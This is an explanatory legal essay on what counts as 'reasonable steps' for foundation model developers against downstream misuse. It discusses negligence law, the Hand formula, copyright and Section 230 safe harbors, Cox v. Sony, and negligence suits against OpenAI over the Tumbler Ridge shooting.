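# What counts as reasonable steps for foundation model developers against downstream misuse

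## What "reasonable steps" means in law and how a safe harbor works

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many people and companies can adapt to many uses. When someone uses such a model to harm others, the liability of its developer, the company that trained and released it, may depend on whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. This test comes from negligence, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Legislators have also begun to write versions of it into AI bills, and some propose to shield developers who meet a stated standard, a protection known as a safe harbor.

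Suppose a fraudster uses a commercial writing assistant to draft emails in the style of one of a hospital's suppliers, announcing a change of bank account, and to produce matching invoices. The hospital pays $20 million before anyone in its accounts office calls the real supplier. The fraudster is liable, but he has vanished with the money, so the hospital looks for somebody else who can pay.

The fraudster and the deployer stand between the developer and the hospital. The deployer is the company that built the writing assistant on the developer's model and sold it to the fraudster. If the developer published the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can then download and run), there may be no deployer. The fraudster may have downloaded the weights from a hosting site, perhaps in a version that a stranger had altered. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett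 and Anderljung, 2025) points out that such alterations can undo a developer's precautions. For example, a developer may train its model to refuse requests about chemical weapons, and someone downstream may retrain it to answer them. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary draft guidelines from the US standards agency, includes tasks for hosts and deployers but concentrates on the initial developer, who knows most about the model's design and decides how others first get access to it.

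### What the hospital would have to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, by the law professor Choi (2024), explains that the plaintiff must show that each element is more likely than not to be present.

Duty means that the developer owed the hospital an obligation to take care. Modern courts define this broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and in most cases nobody disputes it. Misuse is an exception because, as Choi notes, a person ordinarily has no duty to stop third parties from doing harm unless, for example, he has custody of them or has actively increased the danger. The hospital would argue that the developer increased the danger by selling a skilled forger's assistant, and the developer would answer that it sold a general writing tool.

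Breach means that the developer fell short of reasonable care, that is, failed to take "reasonable steps." The test is objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a technique that competent developers commonly use. On Choi's account, though, the law would not expect it to adopt research that is not yet established among practitioners.

Causation has two parts. The hospital must show that it would have kept its money but for the developer's carelessness, which is difficult if the fraudster could have written convincingly without help or used another model. The hospital may not know that AI played a role. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, make the same point about a victim whose bank login a thief has stolen. The harm must also not be too remote from the carelessness. Courts used to be more willing to hold that a criminal's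 act breaks the chain of causation, but the modern trend is to hold this only if the defendant could not have foreseen the act. AI companies publicly warn about misuse of their own models, which makes it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen it. But courts can interpret foreseeability in different ways, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to diverge, as they have over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings. A developer has a stronger argument if someone retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

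The claim may fail on the element of damage, even though $20 million was lost. Negligence law mainly protects against physical injury and property damage. Courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, partly because such losses can spread so widely that liability would have no obvious limit. A minority of courts allow recovery where they can confine it to an identifiable group. If the missing money had delayed a drug delivery and a patient had died, the patient's family would not face this obstacle, even though the developer's conduct would have been the same.

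In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. Since then, plaintiffs have sued OpenAI for negligence over the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University shootings, so some of these questions are now before the courts.

### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to how much care is enough comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug carelessly adjusted its lines. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured it, and sank. The barge's owner sought damages. The defendants replied that the owner had also been careless, because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

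In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand went through a century of rulings on absent attendants and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary with time and place: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution when

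B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into his formula. He pointed to the short January days and the crowded wartime harbor, where barges were constantly being moved and somebody was likely to do the work badly. He held that in those conditions the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. The attendant would have been a precaution against other people's fault, as a misuse safeguard is, though the men on the tug were only careless and the fraudster is a criminal.

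The ruling matters for AI partly because the court held the owner responsible only for the loss that the precaution would have avoided. The attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the men on the tug would have ignored him, but he could have called for help before it sank. The court therefore reduced the owner's recovery for the sinking but not for the collision. B should then be compared with L multiplied by the *reduction* in P that the precaution achieves.

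In an example with invented numbers, a developer is considering a filter that detects supplier fraud. The filter would cost $1.5 million a year, including computing, staff and the irritation of honest customers whose invoices it blocks by mistake. Without it, there is a 10% chance each year that somebody uses the model for a fraud on the scale of the hospital's, causing a $20 million loss. The filter would stop six in ten such attempts, reducing the chance to 4%.

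The filter would reduce the risk of a $20 million loss from 10% to 4%, which lowers the expected loss by $1.2 million. That is less than the filter costs, so on these numbers a developer without it has not been negligent. Multiplying the full 10% risk by $20 million gives $2 million and wrongly implies that the developer must install the filter, because the filter removes only part of that risk.

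The trouble is that nobody knows the 10%. Keep everything else fixed and vary it:

| Yearly chance of fraud without filter | With filter | Expected loss avoided | Required at a cost of $1.5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $0.6 million | No |
| 10% | 4% | $1.2 million | No |
| 20% | 8% | $2.4 million | Yes |

If the filter stops six attempts in ten, the answer changes at a baseline probability of 12.5%. A developer who thought 5% and 20% equally likely would be exactly at that threshold, and two honest experts could disagree by that much. The filter's success rate is just as uncertain. At a 10% baseline, it would have to stop three attempts in four before the law required it. NIST acknowledges that safeguards are often brittle, that few techniques exist to judge them under real conditions, and that criminals may already have other tools that suit them better, which would further shrink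 the filter's reduction in risk.

NIST suggests a margin of safety that is wider when the risk is more serious or less certain. Common-law courts have sometimes taken a similar approach. In 1966 the Privy Council, hearing an Australian appeal, held that a sensible person guards against even a very small chance of harm if the harm would be great enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a perverse incentive. A developer who carefully measures the probability of harm creates a record that a plaintiff can later use against it, so the fear of liability may discourage measurement. They suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate the risk, or make doing so count as evidence of care.

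### Why industry custom does not settle it

Because juries can't easily estimate P, they may use what other companies do as a shortcut. Hand considered this approach in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, then ran into a gale, and two barges sank. Four other tows had stopped at the breakwater, most of them having received a radio forecast or its equivalent. The two tugs never heard the forecasts because the only radios aboard belonged to the crew and were out of order.

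In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' owner could say that only one line in the trade supplied radios. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and "courts must in the end say what is required". A working radio was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. Strictly, Hand did not need to override custom, because he also found that no custom was settled. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and he was content to say that the ones with radios were right. That narrower ground may matter more for AI developers. If one company runs a fraud filter at modest cost, its competitors will find it harder to call the filter impractical.

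Later courts still cite the case for the rule that custom is only some evidence of reasonable care. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as a strong sign of negligence, but a company that follows them can still lose.

Courts treat doctors and lawyers more leniently, generally judging them by the customs of their own profession. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school is also protected. Choi thinks this approach may suit AI developers better, since their practices change quickly and there is no consensus on the right ones. It would also require experts to state in court what the custom is. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that many leading researchers have close ties to them, so both the custom and the witnesses to it would come largely from the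 defendants and people close to them. Even in medicine, courts do not always defer to custom. In 1974 the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for omitting a glaucoma test that their profession did not require for younger patients.

### The steps a developer can take

Hand's tug owner had one obvious device to buy. A model developer has a longer menu, most of which appears in NIST's draft:

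- Training data: remove material that would teach the model dangerous skills.
- Refusal training: train the model to turn down harmful requests.
- Filters: run separate classifiers over requests and answers, and block what looks like misuse.
- Identity checks: find out who customers are before giving them the riskier functions.
- Monitoring: scan usage for signs of misuse, with people reviewing what the software flags.
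- Bans: restrict or close the accounts of people who misuse the model or try to get round its safeguards.
- Referral to police: report a user whose conduct points to a serious crime.
- Staged release: start with a small audience, or with access through the developer's own servers, and widen it later.

NIST is vague on two of these. It recommends reserving high-risk capabilities for lower-risk users, which is hard to do without knowing who the users are. It also suggests working with law enforcement to track incidents, which falls short of reporting a particular person.

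Some of these safeguards would not have helped the hospital. Nobody can strip business correspondence out of the training data, and a model has little reason to refuse a polite request for an invoice. Monitoring is more likely to have helped, because the emails, new bank details and invoices look suspicious together even though none of them does alone. An identity check might at least have given the police a name. If the developer has published the weights, most of these safeguards no longer work, because the fraudster can run the model on his own machine, where the developer can't monitor or ban him, and can train the refusals out. The safeguards that remain are largely the steps the developer took before release, including the decision to release. How well each safeguard performs in tests is a separate question, on which NIST says only that effectiveness varies widely.

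### Standards and rules

"Take reasonable care" is a standard. It sets a goal, and a court decides afterwards whether someone met it. "Run a fraud filter on every account" would be a rule. The developer knows in advance what to do, and a court only has to check whether it did. A standard can apply to new technology without being amended, but what it requires is uncertain until somebody sues. A rule costs less to follow and enforce, but it can become outdated, and a company can comply with its wording without reducing the risk.

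The two mix in practice. If a developer breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of harm the statute is meant to prevent, a court may treat the breach as negligence in itself. Published technical standards can also help define "reasonable" if they are specific enough, though Choi doubts that the early ones are. NIST's general framework for AI risk, for instance, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment".

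Colorado has recently moved from a standard towards rules. Its 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That harm differs from misuse, but the legal device is the same. The governor signed the act's repeal on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), weeks before the act was due to take effect. The replacement, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, drops the duty of care in favor of a disclosure regime, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) welcomes the change as the removal of "vague standards". A business can comply more easily with a duty to disclose, but that duty does not oblige it to make anything safer.

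Proposals in Washington are moving towards the open standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a federal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state AI laws. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm from their models even if they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. For open-weight models, that liability would cover foreseeable harm for five years after release.

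### Forms of protection

By default, compliance with regulations is only evidence of reasonable care. A legislature can give compliance more weight, and the ways of doing so differ mainly in who has to prove what.

| Form | What the victim must prove | What the developer must prove | If the developer qualified but was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | No proof of carelessness will help | That the law covers this kind of company and claim | The victim recovers nothing |
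| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | All four elements, with enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption | That it met the standard which triggers the presumption | The victim can still win |
| Affirmative defense | All four elements | Every condition of the defense | The developer wins, unless care is one of the conditions |
| Reduced penalty | All four elements, as usual | That it met the conditions for the reduction | The victim gets compensation; fines or punitive damages shrink |

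Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, is the familiar example of immunity. It bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Choi reports substantial doubt that it covers AI developers, since the model itself produces the output. Van der Merwe and colleagues think equally broad immunity for frontier AI would be a mistake. Copyright law's safe harbor for internet providers, by contrast, is conditional, and the provider has to show that it met the conditions.

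A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care may give developers very little protection, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness and can overcome the presumption with ordinary evidence. It helps developers more when the statute also demands stronger proof than usual or limits the kinds of evidence that can defeat it. An affirmative defense puts the burden of proof on the developer, who loses the defense if the evidence on any condition is evenly balanced, so keeping records is valuable.

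van der Merwe and colleagues are wary even of conditional shields. A developer who is already immune gains nothing in court from doing more than the conditions ask, and safety practice could freeze at whatever level the legislature happened to write down. How much this matters depends on the conditions. If the hospital's developer need only have published a safety policy, it wins by producing the document, and the missing fraud filter never comes up. If it must show that it took reasonable care against foreseeable misuse, the parties are back to arguing about B, P and L, with the burden of proof now on the developer. A condition somewhere between, such as a filter that stops a stated share of test frauds, would give both sides something to check, but somebody would have to keep the test up to date as the fraudsters changed their methods.

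## Internet providers and copyright: from the takedown safe harbor to Cox v. Sony

In 1998, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which added section 512 to the US copyright statute. This section protects an internet company from damages when its users infringe copyright, provided that the company takes certain steps to address the infringement. Courts have spent much of the time since working out what those conditions mean.

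Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, lists four kinds of protected service: connecting customers to the internet, storing temporary copies, hosting what users post, and linking to material elsewhere. A host must remove material promptly once it receives a valid notice from the copyright owner (hence "notice-and-takedown") or otherwise learns of a specific infringement. It also can't profit directly from infringement that it has the power to control. If the user objects, the host puts the material back after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner has sued. These rules don't apply to a company that only supplies the connection, because it has nothing to take down. But all four kinds of company must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

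In return, Section 512 does not require the companies to search for infringement by their users. Courts have held that a host has to act only when it knows of specific infringing material, because a broader requirement would amount to a duty to search. Under a similar bargain, a model developer would have to deal with the fraudster's account once somebody reported it, but would not have to run a fraud filter.

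### Thirteen strikes

Cox Communications, a US internet provider with about 4.5 million customers at the time, had a repeat-infringer policy. The music publisher BMG sued Cox in 2014 over customers sharing songs, and the Fourth Circuit's decision in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018) depended partly on whether Cox had "reasonably implemented" that policy.

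On paper, Cox's policy was to do nothing about the first complaint against a customer and to send warning emails for the next six. After the eighth and ninth, the customer saw a warning page and could click it away. Further complaints led to suspensions, which ended once the customer had spoken to a technician. Cox first considered termination at the thirteenth complaint, but it was not automatic. Cox counted no more than one complaint per customer per day, capped the number it would process from any one copyright owner, and reset each customer's count every six months.

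The judges accepted that providers need some freedom in designing their policies, and they looked at whether Cox enforced its thirteen-strike policy rather than ruling that thirteen strikes were too many. Much of the evidence came from Cox's own emails. In 2009 the manager of its abuse team told staff that they could reactivate customers whom Cox had terminated for infringement and restart their strike count, which he called an "unwritten semi-policy". He told a colleague that the termination itself satisfied the safe harbor, and that reactivating the customer would bring in a few more weeks of payments. Until September 2012, Cox reactivated every customer it had terminated for infringement during the period at issue.

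Cox then stopped routinely reactivating customers, but it also nearly stopped terminating them, going from an average of 15.5 terminations a month to fewer than one. Over the next two years it issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions and terminated 21 customers, at least 17 of them for unpaid bills or excessive bandwidth use. Cox had a strict three-strike rule for bandwidth. One manager chose not to terminate a customer who had already had an "absolute last chance", noting that the customer paid over $400 a month. Cox also deleted millions of notices from BMG's agent without reading them, because they contained settlement offers that it refused to pass on.

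Cox argued that it lacked actual knowledge of infringement and that circumstances had not been "appropriate" for termination. But the safe harbor is an affirmative defense, so Cox had to prove that it qualified. It could not produce any criteria its staff had used to decide what was appropriate, or identify any customer it had cut off after a final warning. The Fourth Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to reject the defense without sending it to the jury.

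Few plaintiffs will find emails as frank as these. A more discreet company with the same thirteen-strike policy and a few dozen real terminations might well have kept its protection. Measuring a company mainly against its own policy is also awkward, because a policy that promises less is easier to follow. The judges did at least examine what the company did as well as what its policy said. Under that approach, a developer with a written rule for banning fraudsters would have to show its record of bans and what happened to the banned accounts afterwards.

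However, the appeals court overturned BMG's $25 million verdict because the trial judge had told the jury that Cox could be liable if it "should have known" of the infringement. The court held that this was a negligence standard, and that contributory infringement (liability for contributing to somebody else's infringement) required at least willful blindness, meaning suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Whether Cox qualified for the safe harbor therefore depended on how reasonably it had acted, but unreasonable conduct alone could not make it liable.

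### The billion-dollar verdict

Sony Music and other record companies brought a similar case over infringement in 2013 and 2014. Their agent had sent Cox 163,148 notices. In that period, Cox terminated 32 customers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. That figure is Cox's own, and some customers who seemed to stop may only have hidden their copying better. But if the figure is even roughly right, Cox's policy achieved most of what copyright owners wanted, even though the judges in the BMG case had found that it barely amounted to a policy.

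The jury awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory infringement but rejected the record companies' other theory, that Cox had profited directly from infringement it could control. It therefore ordered a new trial on damages.

The Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (reproduced by FindLaw), Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider induced infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it promoted its software as a tool for copying music. A plaintiff can also show that the provider tailored its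 service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it had sent warnings and suspended accounts, and people use the internet for many lawful things.

Ochoa points out that appeal courts had taken a different view for over fifty years, imposing liability on anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. He finds little in the majority opinion beyond assertion. Cotropia and Gibson, in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, agree that the reasoning is poor but welcome the result, because it gives lower courts a workable rule.

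### What happened to the incentive

The record companies had argued that Congress would not have created a safe harbor for providers that terminate repeat infringers unless providers that kept serving them could be liable. Thomas answered that section 512 only creates defenses and does not make anyone liable. The section also expressly provides that failing to qualify for the safe harbor should not count against a provider that has another defense.

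In a concurrence joined by Justice Jackson, Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to this part of the ruling. She read the 1998 statute as giving providers an incentive to take "reasonable steps" against infringement, in exchange for knowing that they need not respond to every instance. She wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence" because a provider can now sell a connection to every known infringer "without lifting a finger". Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would have no future effect under such a rule.

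The problem is general, as the earlier example of the $1.5 million fraud filter shows. Without the filter, there is a 10% yearly chance of a $20 million fraud. Suppose a legislature offers full immunity to any developer that installs one. If the hospital would be sure to win its lawsuit, a developer without the filter can expect to pay an average of $2 million a year, so installing it saves money. If courts are so doubtful about duty that the hospital would win only one such case in ten, the expected payout falls to $200,000 a year, and the developer saves money by declining the offer. Leaving legal fees aside, installing the filter saves money only if the hospital's chance of winning exceeds 75%.

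A safe harbor is therefore worth only as much as the liability it removes. That matters for AI bills that offer protection in return for safeguards, because nobody yet knows how much liability developers face without that protection.

Sotomayor was writing about companies that supply connections, and hosts are in a different position. Ochoa expects hosts to keep their takedown procedures because a copyright owner can still sue a host for direct infringement, or for profiting from infringement it could have controlled. Neither claim requires proof of intent, and Section 512 protects hosts against both.

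### Twitter, gunmakers and aiding a wrong

Sotomayor would have decided the case under the older law of aiding and abetting, which the Supreme Court had considered in two other recent cases about companies and their customers' crimes.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute. The companies knew that the group used their services to recruit and raise money. The court held unanimously that this did not amount to aiding the attack, because a defendant must consciously take part in the wrong to help it succeed. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* stresses that the court saw the recommendation algorithms as passive and "agnostic" about content, since they matched users with Islamic State videos in the same way as with any other videos.

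*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned guns that traffickers had carried to Mexican drug cartels. A 2005 federal statute protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over criminals' use of their products, with an exception for makers who knowingly break gun laws. To fit this exception, Mexico argued that the makers had aided illegal sales by rogue dealers. The court unanimously rejected this argument. The makers mostly sold to middlemen, and Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales they had assisted or shown that they treated rogue dealers differently from honest ones.

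A developer accused of aiding a fraud would cite both cases, along with *Cox*. It sells the same model to everyone, and most people use it lawfully, but it may know much more about its customers than Cox did. Cox could learn from a copyright notice which connection was used, but not who used it. Sotomayor thought this decisive, because the user might be anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can read the request for a forged invoice. If its software flags the fraudster's account, a reviewer sees the new bank details, and the company leaves the account open, the developer comes closer to Sotomayor's example of a person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone.

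The developer of an open-weight model is in a better position on this point. Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating Cox like Sony in the 1984 Betamax case, where the court declined to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders. Sony had no further dealings with its buyers and could not tell which of them were copying films illegally, whereas Cox continued to serve the same customers. A developer who publishes weights is more like Sony in the Betamax case. Developers who have given up the ability to monitor use therefore have the least reason to take care under the law of aiding, which may also discourage others from examining their logs closely.

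### When the model composes the output

Cox transmitted files that its customers had chosen and other people had made, whereas a foundation model generates the content itself, such as a fraudulent email. In copyright cases, plaintiffs can therefore also accuse the developer of making the infringing copy, without having to argue that it helped users infringe.

So far *Cox* has mainly removed claims that AI developers helped users infringe. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed the *New York Times* and *Daily News* claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement, after the newspapers agreed to drop those claims against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Midjourney, which makes an image model, argues that *Cox* also defeats the film studios' contributory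 claim against it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios reply that they can still sue over intentional promotion of infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Some contributory claims have survived. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a case in which authors accused NVIDIA of giving customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its AI toolkit as a whole had many lawful uses, but the judge considered the scripts alone and thought it plausible that they had none. In another case, a photographer said Twitter had ignored all of the more than 100 takedown notices he sent. The judge let his claim proceed, observing that Cox, by contrast, had at least tried to discourage infringement.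 Both rulings assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The second is hard to reconcile with the majority's statement that inaction is not enough for liability, but it suggests that some judges will continue to favor companies that try to discourage infringement.

These copyright rules do not decide whether a developer has been negligent. Thomas started from the fact that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and he was reluctant to add to the few exceptions the court had already recognized. Negligence holds a company responsible for its own carelessness. State courts developed it without a statute, and the Supreme Court does not have final authority over it. Even federal trademark law has a looser test than *Cox*. Ochoa notes that a manufacturer can be liable under trademark law for continuing to supply someone it "has reason to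 know" is infringing.

The rulings may still influence state judges deciding whether a developer owes a duty to strangers. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court remarked that the plaintiffs had identified no duty requiring communications companies to cut off customers they discovered using the service for illegal ends. A developer would quote that remark. The hospital would answer that the developer's tool wrote the forgery, whereas a phone company does not help write its customers' messages.

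### Section 230, a shield without conditions

The immunity in section 230 does not apply to copyright, which is one reason section 512 exists. For most other claims, section 230 is far more generous than section 512. It covers information that somebody else provided, and the service does not have to take reasonable steps, or any steps, to qualify. Congress left out such a condition because in 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it screened its message boards, so a company that screened content faced more liability than one that did not.

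Commentators disagree about whether a model's output counts as information provided by someone else. Former congressman Chris Cox (no relation to the internet provider), who co-wrote section 230, says that it does not cover what ChatGPT writes, according to Reason. Crowell & Moring argue that the protection extends to generative AI. Developers may argue that a chatbot only remixes its training data, but Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this argument should fail if the false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. The article also reports that no court had explicitly extended section 230 to generative output. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies the protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025).

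Two rulings by the same federal judge on March 24, 2026 suggest where section 230's protection ends. Both concerned scammers who used advertisements on Meta's platforms to lure people into buying Chinese penny stocks, then sold their own shares at a profit. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and section 230 defeated the claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, they alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge as reasoning that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' prompting, "but that language is still the creation of Meta."

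The hospital's case looks much like *Bouck*. The fraudster supplied the false bank account, and the model wrote the email that made it believable. If he had written the email himself and used the model only to correct his spelling, the developer would have a stronger claim to protection.

The *Bouck* judge also allowed a negligence claim to proceed because Meta had allegedly done more than "sit idle" while fraudsters used its platforms. Meta said that software, not people, had screened the advertisements. The judge was not persuaded, because Meta had chosen to leave the screening to software. Goldman, a law professor, complains that the judge did not properly address the hard question of when a company knows what its software has processed. That question would arise with almost any model developer, because no staff could read every conversation.

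The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June. Because they had argued that Meta's own false statements led them to buy shares, the judge held that a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims. A company that loses section 230 protection can be sued, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. Even without a safe harbor, a developer's precautions can help its defense. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court treated OpenAI's extensive work on reducing errors as evidence that the company had not been negligent.

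### Protection in return for reasonable steps

In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), the law professor Danielle Citron and the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes objected that courts had extended section 230's protection to sites that encouraged abuse, including some that solicited nude photographs of people who had not consented. They proposed amending the law so that a service would keep its protection only if it took reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses. What counted as reasonable would depend on the service, so a small blog would not have to do the same things as a social network with millions of daily posts. Citron later told Congress that courts should judge a company's moderation practices as a whole, rather than its handling of the post in the lawsuit.

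This proposal would make section 230 work like the repeat-infringer condition in section 512, but without the list of procedures. It is the opposite of proposals to bar liability for third parties' use of AI models. A developer would have to defend its safeguards, but it could fail to stop a few clever fraudsters without losing its protection.

The main practical objection to a reasonable-steps test is that a company would not learn early in a lawsuit whether it is protected. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the chief value of section 230 is that it gets weak cases dismissed at the start. A judge can often see from the complaint that a user wrote the offending post. Whether a company took reasonable steps depends on evidence, so it would first have to hand over its emails and pay experts, and a small company might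 settle a case it would have won. The Ninth Circuit already reduced this advantage in August 2026, when it held that a company cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal to grant section 230 protection (Cope 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). But the objection still applies to claims that a judge would otherwise dismiss at once. *BMG v. Cox* illustrates these costs, though it also shows that a company's emails can reveal facts that nothing else would.

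Critics also fear that companies unsure what is reasonable would remove lawful material to be safe. Notice-and-takedown provides some evidence on this. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million that copyright owners and their agents had sent over six months, almost all to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would imply about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the whole set. Including these mismatches, 28.4% of the sample raised some clear question about validity, such as a possible fair use or a failure to identify the material properly.

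A questionable request may still be valid, and these figures do not measure how much lawful material was removed. Most of the requests came from automated systems aimed at search results, which may make different mistakes from a person complaining about a single video. But the study's interviews with online services support the critics. Some services said they removed material when in doubt because they feared losing the safe harbor, and that users rarely sent counter-notices. Many smaller services, however, received few notices, checked them by hand and thought the system worked tolerably well. The study did not establish how much takedowns reduced infringement overall.

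The safe harbor encourages hosts to remove too much. A host may owe up to $150,000 for wrongly leaving a film online but usually owes nothing for wrongly removing a home video. If a legislature protected AI developers that blocked suspected fraud but set no penalty for blocking honest invoices, developers would have the same reason to block too much.

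## The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University shootings: negligence claims against OpenAI

On February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured around two dozen other people, and killed herself. She had talked to ChatGPT about gun violence, and OpenAI had banned her account eight months before the shootings. Survivors and bereaved families are suing OpenAI for negligence. They must prove that the company owed a duty of care to people it had never dealt with, but unlike the record companies in *Cox*, they do not have to prove that it intended any wrong.

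### The ban, the shooting and the lawsuits

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. One family alleges in its lawsuit that the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", as Bond reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that it closed the account and did not tell the police. Staff debated whether to alert the police and decided not to, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

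The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that management overruled them. Some victims blame Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs team, or someone under him, and say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified the decision. British Columbia's government blames Altman and other leaders, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

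The victims make the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they expect to prove but cannot yet. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that public relations played no role and that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. If the decision was careless, OpenAI is responsible whichever employee made it, so the dispute matters mainly for punitive damages, which California allows against a company only if its senior people committed or approved malicious, oppressive or fraudulent conduct.

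After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The letter confirms that OpenAI did not alert the police, but not that it had a legal duty to do so. If the cases moved to British Columbia, the plaintiffs could not use the letter to prove fault, because a 2006 provincial statute makes apologies inadmissible for that purpose.

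Seven families sued OpenAI in San Francisco's federal court in April. They alleged that the company had chosen not to warn the police and that ChatGPT's design was inherently dangerous (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). They also accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, which is harder to prove after *Taamneh*. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. British Columbia sued on September 21. It wants money for a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

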